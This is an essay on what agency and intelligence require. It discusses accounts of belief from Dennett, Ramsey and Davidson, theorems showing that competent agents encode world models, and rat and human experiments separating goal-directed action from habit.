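The usual objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, is that on Dennett's view thermostats, laptops and robots controlled by a lookup table like Block's would all have beliefs. Dennett can partly reply that he recommends the intentional stance when the other two are impractical, and anyone can predict a thermostat from its design. But then whether something counts as a believer depends on how much the observer knows about it. A program might be an intentional system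 for its opponent but not for an engineer with unlimited patience. Dennett accepts this, but it is awkward for anyone who wants the belief to explain why the action happened, because the engineer's patience has no effect on what causes the program's moves.

On this account, a system has beliefs if people can predict its behavior by assuming it is rational. People can predict a system this way if it reliably finds good ways to reach many goals, so adding beliefs to the success definition changes very little.

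### Reading beliefs off bets

The third account starts from choices. The philosopher Frank Ramsey outlined it in 1926 and the statistician Leonard Savage worked it out in full in 1954. Suppose someone can have either a sum of money for certain or a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. She prefers the ticket to any sum below £8, prefers any sum above £8 to the ticket, and doesn't mind which she gets at exactly £8. If each extra pound is worth the same to her, her probability *p* for rain must satisfy *p* × 10 = 8, so *p* is 0.8. More generally, if she is indifferent between *a* for certain and a gamble that gives *b* if the event happens and *c* if it doesn't, then

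$$p = \frac{U(a) - U(c)}{U(b) - U(c)}$$

where *U* is the value of each outcome to her.

The values also come from choices. Someone who doesn't mind whether a £10 prize is on heads or tails must think the two equally likely. If the least cash she would accept for a ticket that pays £10 on heads is £5, then £5 is halfway in value between nothing and £10 for her. If she would accept as little as £4, then £4 is halfway. Repeating this with other prizes gives a scale of utilities to use in the formula.

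This works only if her choices are coherent. If she would pay £8 for the ticket on rain and £4 for a ticket that pays £10 if it stays dry, anyone could sell her both for £12. She would then collect £10 whatever the weather and lose £2. Her prices imply a probability of 0.8 for rain and 0.4 for dry weather, which add up to more than 1, so no single probability of rain fits both prices.

The method assumes that she can compare any two options, and that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. It also assumes that the prize is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. If rain would spoil her day and £10 would cheer her up, she may pay more for the ticket on rain than her probability justifies, and the formula will then overestimate that probability.

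Savage proved that someone who satisfies conditions like these chooses *as if* maximizing expected utility. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that this doesn't show whether the agent has learned anything about the world. It may be possible to fit beliefs and utilities even to a policy that picks actions at random. The paper adds that most current AI systems don't satisfy the conditions. Bets are a good way to measure the strength of an agent's beliefs if it has them, but a mechanism with no internal state that represents the probability of rain could also make coherent bets.

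### Does a believer need the concept of belief?

Donald Davidson set a much higher standard for having beliefs, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in two steps. First, a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief. Someone who believes there is a coin in her pocket will be surprised to find the pocket empty. According to Davidson, being surprised involves recognizing that one's belief was false, which requires the concepts of belief and falsity. Second, the concept of belief requires language. Understanding that a belief can be false means understanding that there is an objective world it can be wrong about. Davidson thought that creatures learn this only by comparing their beliefs with other people's, which requires interpreting speech.

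Davidson's premise implies that no animal without language has beliefs, and presumably no young infant does either. If intelligence requires beliefs, then a chimpanzee that works out how to break a window with a stone isn't intelligent. Most people would rather reject Davidson's premise than accept this conclusion.

Peter Carruthers explains how a creature can be surprised without thinking about its own beliefs. Surprise needs only a mechanism that detects a conflict between two contents, such as "there is a coin in the pocket" and "there is no coin in the pocket", and then widens the eyes and directs attention to the pocket. The mechanism doesn't have to represent that anyone believes either content. This seems right, because correcting a belief is different from thinking about beliefs. A robot vacuum that bumps into a chair where its map shows empty floor can correct the map without having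 the concept of a map.

Davidson also asked what exactly Fido is supposed to believe. Fido might believe that the cat is in the tree, or that the small furry thing is in the tallest object in the yard, and since he can't speak, there seems to be no way to tell which. In *Intentionality*, Allen (2001) thinks experiments can narrow this down. People who call something a squirrel may know that squirrels are related to rats, and dogs presumably don't. If researchers found out which differences dogs are sensitive to, they could describe a dog's belief in wordy English that explicitly excludes human associations like this one.

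Another reply is that some animals may have the concept of belief after all, though this is difficult to establish. Bennett considers an animal whose call makes its companions hide under a bush. It might be trying to make them believe that a predator is near, but it might simply have learned that calling gets them under the bush. There would be better evidence if the companions responded in many different ways, each suited to the same piece of information, and the caller exploited this.

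Unlike other believers, an agent with the concept of belief can suspect that it is wrong and look for evidence before acting. This ability is a good reason for regarding the concept as a sign of higher intelligence, but not for making it a condition for having beliefs. Psychologists who study animals usually ask a more modest question, such as whether a rat stops pressing a lever once food arrives just as often without pressing.

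### Does success require a world model?

Brooks, who built the reactive robots, argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can act intelligently by constantly looking at it. Richens and colleagues proved that constantly looking at the world isn't enough for an agent to succeed at a sufficiently wide range of long tasks.

The environments considered here have a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. A world model is a set of estimates of these transition probabilities that are correct to within some margin.

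The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, meaning that its actions depend on the goal it has been given and on what has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine in a fixed series of steps or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

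Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent is rational or contains any particular mechanism. They assume only that it is competent up to some depth *n*. For every goal of that depth or less,

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \geq (1-\delta) \times P(\text{best possible agent succeeds})$$

where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 90% of the time and δ is 0.2, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

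The proof shows how to recover the transition probabilities by giving the agent goals and watching its first action. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability 0.3. An observer who doesn't know this probability tells the robot to either flash its light or sound its horn, then press the button ten times. The robot succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times after it flashes the light, or more than *k* times after it sounds the horn. The robot cannot control how often the door opens, so it should start with the signal for the likelier result.

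| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | horn |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | horn |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | horn |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | light |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | light |

The best possible robot switches from the horn to the light at *k* = 3. Dividing 3 by the ten presses gives an estimate of 0.3, which is exactly right. But a door that opened with probability 0.33 would give the same switching point, so a more precise estimate requires more presses. The estimate is also less precise if the robot is less competent. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot may choose the less likely result as long as that result is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate from 0.2 to 0.4. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome yields a complete world model.

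If *p* is the true probability and *p̂* the estimate, the error satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Each press adds two sub-goals and the signal adds one, so ten presses make a goal of depth 21. For the door and a failure rate of 0.2, the error is at most 0.16 with ten presses and 0.05 with a hundred. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have an error below 0.05 if it maintains that rate for goals up to a depth of 2,001. The bound is much less demanding for rare events. An agent can be fairly competent and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability of something that happens once in a thousand tries.

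Richens and colleagues call an agent myopic if it pursues only goals that it must reach in the very next step. They proved that nobody can learn anything about the size of the transition probabilities from the choices of even a perfect myopic agent, because such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It will choose the same action whether its two options would work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. So the theorem gives no reason to think that a thermostat or a simple reflex agent needs a world model.

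Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. At a depth of 100, the average error of the recovered model fell from 0.156 for the least trained agents to 0.032 for the most trained. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked on average. The experiment supports the recovery procedure, but it doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one, because these agents were built to learn a model and plan with it.

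### How much competence the theorem assumes

The model can be recovered even from choices between simple goals. This answers a possible objection to the proof, which is that a goal such as "Have the door open at most three times in ten" is nearly a question about the probability that the door opens, so it is unsurprising that an agent has to know the probability to choose well. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) recovers the model from choices between just two sequences, such as having the door open twice in a row or stay shut five times in a row. It also shows that agents can't avoid the result by choosing at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. With a failure rate of one half, an agent could toss a coin between the two sequences every time, and nothing about the door could be inferred from its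 choices.

A more serious difficulty is that real agents are good at some things and hopeless at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that if a policy looks only at the current state and the goal and is less than perfect, no failure rate below 1 holds for it at every depth. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which needs competence only up to a fixed depth, but it does make competence at all goals look like an unrealistic assumption. Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends on that transition alone. If the agent does well on these goals, its choices imply an estimate with an error of at most

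$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

For the door, with *n* = 100 and a failure rate of 0.05, this is about 0.017. The tester has to supply the true probability to check the agent against it, so the method is better for confirming what an agent knows than for learning about the world from the agent.

To succeed, an agent needs accurate beliefs only about the steps its success depends on. An agent that shops online may need to know what happens when it logs in or submits a form, but it can be completely wrong about pages it never needs.

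### Cause and effect

Richens and Everitt (2024) earlier proved a similar theorem in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, about agents that cope with changes in the environment instead of changes of goal. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. The doctor must judge which patients are at risk without experimenting on them. To judge this well after any such move, the doctor has to know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

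This proof also looks for the point at which a decision changes. Suppose an agent gets a point for guessing correctly whether a lamp is on, and the lamp is normally on 80% of the time. The agent learns that someone has forced the lamp off with probability *q*. It should still guess "on" as long as (1 − *q*) × 0.8 is more than 0.5, so it changes its guess when *q* reaches 0.375. An observer who sees the guess change at 0.375 can calculate the 80% from it. The observer can then repeat the test while someone holds the wall switch up or down. If the agent changes its guess at a different value of *q*, it has information that the switch affects the lamp. Having someone draw the curtains would not change that value, even if the lamp is usually on when they are drawn.

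Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent makes the best decision after every change of this kind, its decisions determine the complete causal model of whatever affects its score, except in a few finely balanced cases. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best, the model has errors in proportion to the shortfall and may lack weak causal links. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred and can adapt to changes in any part of the environment. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as guesses and diagnoses, though Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended.

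Coping with new environments takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer come on together whenever a robot presses a button. To pursue any goal that involves them, the robot only has to know that they go together. But if someone might interfere, such as by unscrewing the bulb, the robot also needs to know whether the lamp triggers the buzzer. A definition of intelligence that requires success in many environments may therefore require knowledge of causes that a definition based on many goals in one environment does not.

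### From information to belief

Richens and colleagues say their theorem concerns a model encoded in the agent's policy, and doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. An observer can calculate the door's probability from the policy even if no state inside the agent represents it. The procedure would recover an excellent world model even from a lookup table of the right actions.

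Dennett gives an example, for another purpose, that illustrates the difference. A sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but can't read English possesses its information only in a weak sense. A visitor could learn a great deal from the books, but they don't affect what the sheikh does. Unlike the books, the policy in the theorem does determine the agent's actions. But a belief must be a state that guides action, and showing that the actions contain information doesn't show that a state with that information produced them.

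Beliefs can also be false, whereas the theorem is about how closely a competent agent must match the true probabilities. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent is competent by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. But this result assumes that the agent has a model.

The other difference is that a world model describes what would follow from an action, while many beliefs are about how things are now. The mouse needs to know where the cat is as well as what cats do. The original theorem assumes that the agent always sees the current state. Cifuentes removes that assumption and finds that the agent's choices still reveal the transition probabilities, even if every state looks the same. The agent needs no belief about where it is, because it makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random until it has met the goal,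 possibly without ever knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that the theorem fails if goals refer only to what the agent can observe, and that it might fail if slow success counted for less.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that agents with low average losses on certain prediction tasks must have internal states that carry predictive information. If two histories call for opposite bets, an agent whose memory was the same after both would bet the same way and lose in one case, so its memory must differ between the two histories. But a memory could distinguish the right histories without containing anything as specific as a belief that the cat is on the left.

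Stronger evidence that an agent uses a belief would come from changing the internal state and checking whether the agent's actions change to match, as some researchers have done with language models. A single state should also affect many actions. If the mouse really has a belief about the cat, that belief should influence where the mouse runs, where it hides and when it comes out.

There is a good practical reason to expect real machines to have such states. A table with a separate answer for every goal would be as impossible to build as Block's, so a machine that does well on many goals must work out its actions from something much smaller. The obvious candidate is information about what leads to what, which the machine can reuse for each new goal. Nobody has proved that this information must take the form of separate beliefs about separate facts. It could instead be spread across the whole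 system in a way that doesn't translate neatly into sentences.

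## Comparing options before acting

Information about what leads to what helps an agent only if it affects what the agent does. The agent can use it for option evaluation, which means comparing the predicted results of its options before acting. But an agent can also do well by repeating whatever has worked before, without comparing options. Psychologists have designed experiments to distinguish option evaluation from this kind of repetition.

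### Running the model once for each action

Adlam and colleagues set three conditions for being an agent. The system must be able to build a world model, work out from it what each of its options would probably lead to, and dependably carry out the option with the highest expected utility. The lecturer on her way to campus meets the first condition by checking the forecast and the bus times and forming a picture of her situation that includes herself. She meets the second by using that picture to compare walking with taking the bus, and the third by taking the option she judged better.

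The second condition requires several copies of the world model, because running the model changes it. Once the lecturer has modelled the walk, the lecturer in the model is on campus with wet books. If she modelled the bus ride from there, she would be modelling a walk to campus followed by a bus ride. She has to model the bus ride from the original situation, so she needs to have kept a copy of it. She could undo the modelled walk step by step, but then she would lose the result she wanted to compare. Uncertainty requires more copies, because if it may or may not rain and the bus may or may not be late, comparing the two actions takes four runs.

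People rarely notice this copying because brains and computers do it so easily. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied, so Adlam and colleagues conclude that a purely quantum system cannot be an agent of this kind. In ordinary systems, the copies needn't be separate files. A neural network in effect copies a unit's value when it passes that value to many other units. Adlam and colleagues accept that, outside the quantum case, the difference between modelling the options and matching a new situation to old ones is a matter of degree.

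The third condition requires an ability, which an agent may sometimes fail to use, so someone who knows the bus is better but absent-mindedly walks is still an agent. A system with an action that reached its goal in all circumstances would never need to deliberate, so Adlam and colleagues would not call it an agent. A definition of intelligence based on success would give the same system the highest score for that goal. This is a good reason to treat the three conditions as an account of agency and to ask separately whether intelligence requires them.

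### Stored values

An agent that doesn't model its options can remember how well each action has paid. Suppose a rat can press a lever, which gives a food pellet half the time, or pull a chain, which gives a drink of sugar solution half the time. A pellet is worth 10 to the rat and a drink is worth 6. A simple learner keeps one number for each action and corrects it after every try:

$$V_{new} = V_{old} + \alpha\,(r - V_{old})$$

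Here *V* is the stored value of the action, *r* is how much its latest outcome was worth, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. After many tries, the stored values settle around 5 for the lever and 3 for the chain, so the rat mostly presses the lever.

An evaluator stores how often the lever gives pellets (half the time) separately from the value of pellets (10), and multiplies the two when it has to choose. It also gets 5 for the lever and 3 for the other option, so it also presses the lever.

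Now the pellets become worthless to the rat, perhaps because it ate some in another cage and was then sick.

| | Lever | Chain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, before | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | lever |
| Evaluator, after | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | chain |
| Stored values, before | 5 | 3 | lever |
| Stored values, after | 5 | 3 | lever |

The evaluator switches without pressing the lever again. The stored value of 5 can't change this way because it doesn't record that the reward was pellets. It could equally have come from a guaranteed reward worth 5 or a one-in-four chance of a reward worth 20. It falls only when the rat presses the lever and gets nothing it wants. With a learning rate of 0.2, it drops to 4, then 3.2, then 2.56, so the rat moves to the chain after three presses. With a learning rate of 0.05, the move takes ten presses.

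Edward Thorndike, who founded the experimental study of animal learning in the 1890s, thought animals lacked even stored values. Blaisdell (2008), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, describes how Thorndike shut cats in boxes they could open by pulling a string or pressing a lever. At first a cat clawed and bit at everything, but over repeated trials it gradually stopped making useless movements and escaped faster. Thorndike concluded that escaping had strengthened a link between the box and the movement that worked, and that the cat never learned that the movement opened the door. Psychologists call an action that depends on such a link a habit. Like a stored value, a habit results from past rewards but contains no information about what they were.

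Three wasted presses do little harm, so stored values and habits work well as long as things rarely change. They are much worse in situations the agent hasn't met before. Adlam and colleagues point out that a system with only stored answers has to interpolate, which means treating a new case like the nearest old ones. Someone who had learned to take the bus in rain and in cold weather would also take it in freezing rain, when there might be no buses. Someone with a model of how ice affects roads can get this right the first time. Evaluating options therefore seems to help an agent succeed in a wide range of environments, though an agent that never met anything unexpected could do without it.

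### A belief criterion and a desire criterion

A psychologist can't tell whether a rat is evaluating just by watching it press a lever for food. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate a condition they proposed in 1990 for calling an animal's action intentional. Experiments must provide evidence that the action comes from the rational interaction of a belief about what the action brings about and a desire for that result.

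This gives two criteria. Under the belief criterion, the rat must press because it believes that pressing produces food, so it should press less if pressing no longer affects whether food arrives. Under the desire criterion, it must press because it currently wants that food, so it should press less once it stops wanting it. These criteria match the two quantities the evaluator multiplies, the chance of a pellet and its value. In a 2016 definition in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* (Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science), Dickinson adds that the belief and desire must combine "in a way that rationalizes the action as instrumental for attaining the goal".

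### Making the food worthless

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats explore a maze once a day for ten days without finding food. On the eleventh day the rats found food in the last box, and from the twelfth day they made far fewer wrong turns. They had learned the layout as well as rats that had found food from the beginning. This is hard to explain if learning consists only of rewards strengthening movements, because the rats had received no reward for the first ten days. But as Blaisdell notes, the food that arrived on the eleventh day might itself have strengthened the right turns very quickly. A cleaner test would change how much the animal values the food without giving it any new experience of the action.

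Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson carried out such a test in 1981. They first taught rats to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they gave the rats the same food with a mild toxin that upset their stomachs, until the rats were very reluctant to eat the food. When they put the rats back with the lever, the rats were also reluctant to press it. The illness could not have taught them anything about pressing, because no lever was present when they fell ill.

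In the usual procedure, the lever gives no food during the final test, so a rat can't learn then that pressing now brings something nasty. But any rat will gradually give up on a lever that gives nothing, whether or not it still likes the food. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes comparing these rats with a second group that gets the same food and toxin, but on different days, and so still likes the food. If the first group presses less than the second, the difference must come from what the food is worth to them.

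In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla ruled out the possibility that disgust makes a rat less active in general, using a design much like the worked example. Each rat learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, with pellets and sugar solution as the two foods. The experimenters then used a toxin to make one food unpleasant. The rats did less of the action that had earned that food and carried on with the other. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson got the same pattern without a toxin, by letting rats eat as much as they wanted of one food for an hour before the test. Rats that behave like this must have stored which action leads to which food.

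Unlike the evaluator in the example, however, the rats did not stop pressing completely. Some researchers have taken the remaining presses as a sign of habit. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, give two other explanations. The rats might have been checking whether the lever still worked, or the toxin might not have made the food completely worthless to them.

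The rat also has to find out that its tastes have changed. According to Blaisdell, devaluation usually reduces pressing only if the rat has encountered the food again since its illness, and early experiments failed because the rats had not. Similarly, Heyes and Dickinson write that a rat that goes from hungry to thirsty works harder for sugar water only if it has previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe a case in which the adjustment is easier. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever for either salty or plain water. When both groups were later short of salt, the rats that had pressed for salty water pressed more, even though the lever now gave nothing.

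Even a rat can want something it is not disposed to enjoy, and its choice depends on what it wants. Butterfill (2001) emphasises this in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*. A rat that has become averse to sugar solution but hasn't tasted it since will at first press a lever as vigorously as a rat that likes it. According to Butterfill, the rat doesn't yet know about its aversion and still wants the sugar. Vigorous pressing alone can't establish this, because a rat acting out of habit would press just as hard. The better evidence is that a suitable taste of the food before the test is enough to change how much the rat later presses.

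### Making the action pointless

Devaluation tests the desire criterion. Researchers test the belief criterion with contingency degradation, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* (Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre, 2013) explains. After an animal has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenters start giving it the same food whether or not it presses, and the animal presses less.

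In the worked example, the chance of a pellet was 0.5 after a press and zero otherwise, so each press was worth 5 more than doing nothing. If pellets also arrive half the time without a press, pressing adds nothing. Pellets still follow presses as often as before, and the rat still likes them, so a mechanism that only strengthened rewarded movements would not weaken pressing. But this test doesn't rule out stored values, because the rat experiences the free pellets, and a stored value for doing nothing would also rise to 5. Devaluation is the harder test for stored values because it changes the right choice without any new experience of the actions.

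Under an omission schedule, an animal gets food only if it refrains from a particular action. Peter Holland found in 1979 that rats learned to go to the food tray during a tone that signalled food, even though going there during the tone cancelled the food. An animal that aimed to eat and had accurate information about its situation would have stayed away, although anyone watching would have said that the rats went to the tray in order to eat.

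Heyes and Dickinson report the behaviour of a single pigeon over 40 trials. A light had always come before food, so the pigeon pecked at it. The experimenters then arranged for any peck to cancel the food. At first the bird pecked on every trial and got nothing. Because the light no longer signalled food, the pecking died out. Food then followed the light again, which made the bird resume pecking. The bird went through two full cycles, and Heyes and Dickinson say the pattern can often continue indefinitely. The pecking looks as purposeful as a rat's lever pressing, but it fails the belief criterion.

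### How an action becomes a habit

The same action can pass the tests early in training and fail them later. After enough practice, rats that have learned to find the pellets disgusting keep pressing the lever in the final test, even though they would reject a pellet if offered one.

The amount of practice needed to form a habit varies a great deal. When rats can press freely for long sessions, a habit can develop after about 360 rewarded presses. Bouton's laboratory instead trained rats to press only during a 30-second tone, and rewarded the first press after a random interval averaging 30 seconds. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, making the pellets unpleasant still reduced the pressing. About half of the tones had passed without a pellet. When the experimenters made sure that every tone brought at least one, the rats formed a habit, even though they had no more rewarded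 presses than a comparison group that got pellets in only half of the tones. Bouton proposes that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. On this account, they keep evaluating their actions while the result is in doubt, which is roughly when evaluation is most useful.

Animals that act out of habit still have the information they need to evaluate the action. Bouton reports that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make the action depend on its goal again. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that even highly trained animals quickly stop pressing if it actually brings them the food they now dislike.

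Balleine and Dezfouli also warn against inferring too much from failure in these tests. Experimenters call an action a habit when animals that like the food perform it no more than animals that don't. But the animals might still be evaluating the action, only badly, because they are confused, have forgotten which action earns which food, or have trouble combining what they know with what they want. Brain research provides some more positive evidence for two separate processes. According to Dolan and Dayan, damage to one part of a rat's striatum, a structure deep in the brain, makes actions habitual unusually early, while damage to a neighbouring part keeps them sensitive to the food's value even after long training.

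### Habits in people

Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same change in people in 2009. Participants pressed buttons for food, some with little training and some with a lot. After the experimenters made one food less desirable, the participants with little training pressed less for it, but those with a lot of training did not.

Other researchers have struggled to repeat this. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to produce habits in people through extra training. They used several tasks, and two of the attempts were replications of Tricomi's experiment. Eder and Dignath add that many animal experiments have also found no loss of sensitivity after extensive training, and that nobody understands very well what makes habits form.

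These failures weaken the idea that repetition is enough to replace evaluation with habit, so researchers should not assume that a well-practised human action is automatic. People do have habits. They reach for light switches that aren't there and walk to the corner where the armchair used to be. But a laboratory task may be too short, or too obviously a test, for participants to stop thinking about what they are doing.

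How bad the outcome has become may also matter. In one experiment that Eder and Dignath describe, people learned to press keys for red or yellow lemonade, and also learned which symbols went with which drink. Seeing a symbol made them press more for the matching lemonade. The experimenters then made one lemonade taste foul. When participants had to immediately drink what they had earned, its symbol no longer had this effect. When they could take the drinks home in bottles, the effect disappeared at first but later returned. Eder and Dignath conclude that insensitivity to outcomes depends on whether intervention by another process is worth the effort, rather than being built into habits.

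### Model-based and model-free control

Computer scientists had meanwhile developed methods for learning from reward that resemble goal-directed action and habit. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that goal-directed action works like model-based learning, and habit like model-free learning. Dolan and Dayan describe both kinds of learning in terms of states, actions and transitions, which also appear in the theorems about world models, and in terms of utilities, which measure how good or bad each state is at the moment.

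A model-based learner estimates the transitions and uses them to build a tree. The root is the current state, the branches are the possible actions and their results, and the learner searches the tree for the course of action with the highest total utility. If the utilities change, for example because the rat is now thirsty, the learner searches again and may choose a different one. A model-free learner adjusts stored values with a rule like the one above instead of building a tree, so choosing takes almost no computation.

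The theory explains why an animal would both search ahead with a model and store the values of actions. With three actions to choose from at each step, there are 59,049 possible paths after ten steps, and an error in the model can spoil the search's result. Stored values are quick to use and become accurate with enough experience. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever method is less uncertain in the situation, which would explain why practice favours habit.

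Daw and colleagues later designed a task that separates model-free from model-based choice in a single session. Suppose a player chooses between two buttons. The left button usually leads to a red room and the right button to a blue room, but sometimes it is the other way round. In each room the player makes another choice and may win money, with chances that slowly change. Suppose the player presses left, ends up in the blue room, and wins. A model-free player becomes more likely to press left again, because pressing left led to a win, but a model-based player becomes more likely to press right, because that is the usual way to the blue room.

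People's choices mix the two methods, in proportions that vary with training and with how much else they have to think about. Balleine and Dezfouli doubt that the task measures what it should. Participants learn it from instructions as well as from experience, and nobody knows how accurately they estimate the transitions or which features of the situation they count as part of a state. Someone who planned every move using a mistaken model of the task could look model-free. The task therefore provides weaker evidence about people than devaluation does about rats, though the mathematical distinction between the two methods is clear.

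### Skill without deliberation

If intelligent action requires comparing options, much skilled behaviour seems not to count as intelligent. A tennis player returns a serve, and a driver brakes for a child, without considering alternatives. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that the requirement would also lead to a regress. People can deliberate well or badly, so if every act needed earlier deliberation to be intelligent, that deliberation would need earlier deliberation too, and nobody could ever begin.

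Part of the answer is that an agent can evaluate options without deliberating in Ryle's sense. Butterfill describes someone who sees the last bus about to leave and starts running. They may not know whether they are running to catch it or to get the driver to see them and wait. They have a purpose and good reasons to run, but they aren't aware of those reasons as reasons. Butterfill distinguishes such actions from those people perform partly because they find them reasonable. Rats are presumably never aware of reasons in this way, yet they pass the devaluation test. So an agent can predict results and choose accordingly without reflecting on what it is doing. This also stops the regress, because predicting doesn't have to be a further action that the agent decides to perform.

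Some skilled movements are so fast that, as Balleine and Dezfouli observe, a habit could be complete before any evaluation has started. That would explain why people make slips that they immediately regret. For these movements, it seems best to ask whether the agent can compare options, rather than whether it did so before each movement. Eder and Dignath describe a man, Tom, who drinks a beer every day after work out of habit. He no longer drinks it for the taste, but the habit is part of enjoying his evening, which he does want. Similarly, a driver may change gear without thinking but have chosen her destination with care. If the road is closed, she can start to compare routes. A driver who couldn't do this would be less intelligent, even if she changed gear just as smoothly.

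Evaluation and habit may both contribute to a single action. Balleine and Dezfouli describe rats that learned to alternate strictly between two actions, each of which earned a different food. After the rats had stopped responding because neither action earned food any longer, the experimenters gave them a free portion of one of the foods. The rats then performed the action that had usually followed that food, not the one that had earned it, so the food seems to have worked as a cue. In related experiments, a food still prompted the next action after it had been made unpleasant, but the rats acted less vigorously if the food earned by that next action had been made unpleasant. Apparently the cue selected the action, and the rat's evaluation of the outcome then determined how vigorously it acted. If much human skill works this way, the question of whether a skilled action involves evaluation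 will often have no simple answer.

The objection succeeds against any definition that requires an agent to compare options before every intelligent act, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that an intelligent agent must be able to evaluate its options when relying on habit would lead to poor results.

### Flexibility or belief and desire?

A rat that passes both tests has shown that it adjusts its behaviour in certain ways, which Heyes and Dickinson take as evidence of belief and desire. Some critics think an animal can pass the tests without having beliefs and desires, and others think it can have them and still fail.

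de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, hold that associations can account for the kind of decision-making that people usually explain by beliefs and desires. In one version, the thought of a goal brings to mind the action that has obtained it in the past. In the other, the agent first considers an action, and this brings to mind its outcome. A rat of the second kind might think of the lever, be reminded of pellets, feel disgust and turn away. It seems to need no belief that pressing *causes* pellets to arrive, only a link between the two. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) likewise object that some researchers have simply assumed that responding in line with one's motivation indicates causal knowledge.

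Contingency degradation partly answers this worry, because an animal that presses less when pellets are free is sensitive to whether pressing makes a difference, and not only to whether pellets follow. But associations and beliefs are probably not rivals. An association could itself be a belief if it changed when the facts about the lever changed, stayed the same when the rat's appetite changed, and combined with whatever the rat currently wanted. The experiments suggest that the link between lever and pellets does roughly this. Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak have proposed four criteria for animal belief, and the first is the flexible use of information about the world, according to Neuroscience News' *What it means when animals have beliefs*. On that view, flexibility is part of what it is to have a belief.

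Such beliefs may still be very limited. Hurley's *Making sense of animals* suggests that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where their reasons for acting are tied to one context and they can't use them elsewhere. A rat might be able to use its information about the lever only to get food. The lecturer, by contrast, can use her belief about the rain to decide whether to walk, to warn a colleague or to guess that the cricket will be cancelled.

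The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff made the opposite complaint in an article to which Heyes and Dickinson's 1995 paper replies. They argued that no experiment can refute a claim about a single belief, because one can always save the claim by changing some other assumption about the animal. They also thought that the tests neglect how animals evolved and live. Heyes and Dickinson grant the first point. An experimenter who made rats thirsty and saw no change in their pressing might wrongly conclude that the rats weren't acting on a desire, when the rats had never learned what sugar water is like when one is thirsty. But Heyes and Dickinson worry more about attributing desires to animals that aren't acting on them. People are tempted to explain even the way sunflowers turn to the sun by what the flowers want, so a serious theory must specify when such explanations are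 wrong.

In one omission experiment, chicks kept walking towards a food bowl although walking away would have served them better. Allen and Bekoff replied that the chicks still got food about 30% of the time, which was perhaps enough to maintain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson answered that if the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brings food, then food that arrived when it wasn't pecking should have weakened the belief. Instead, that food started it pecking again. This answer is convincing for the pigeon and for any other animal that goes through the same cycle.

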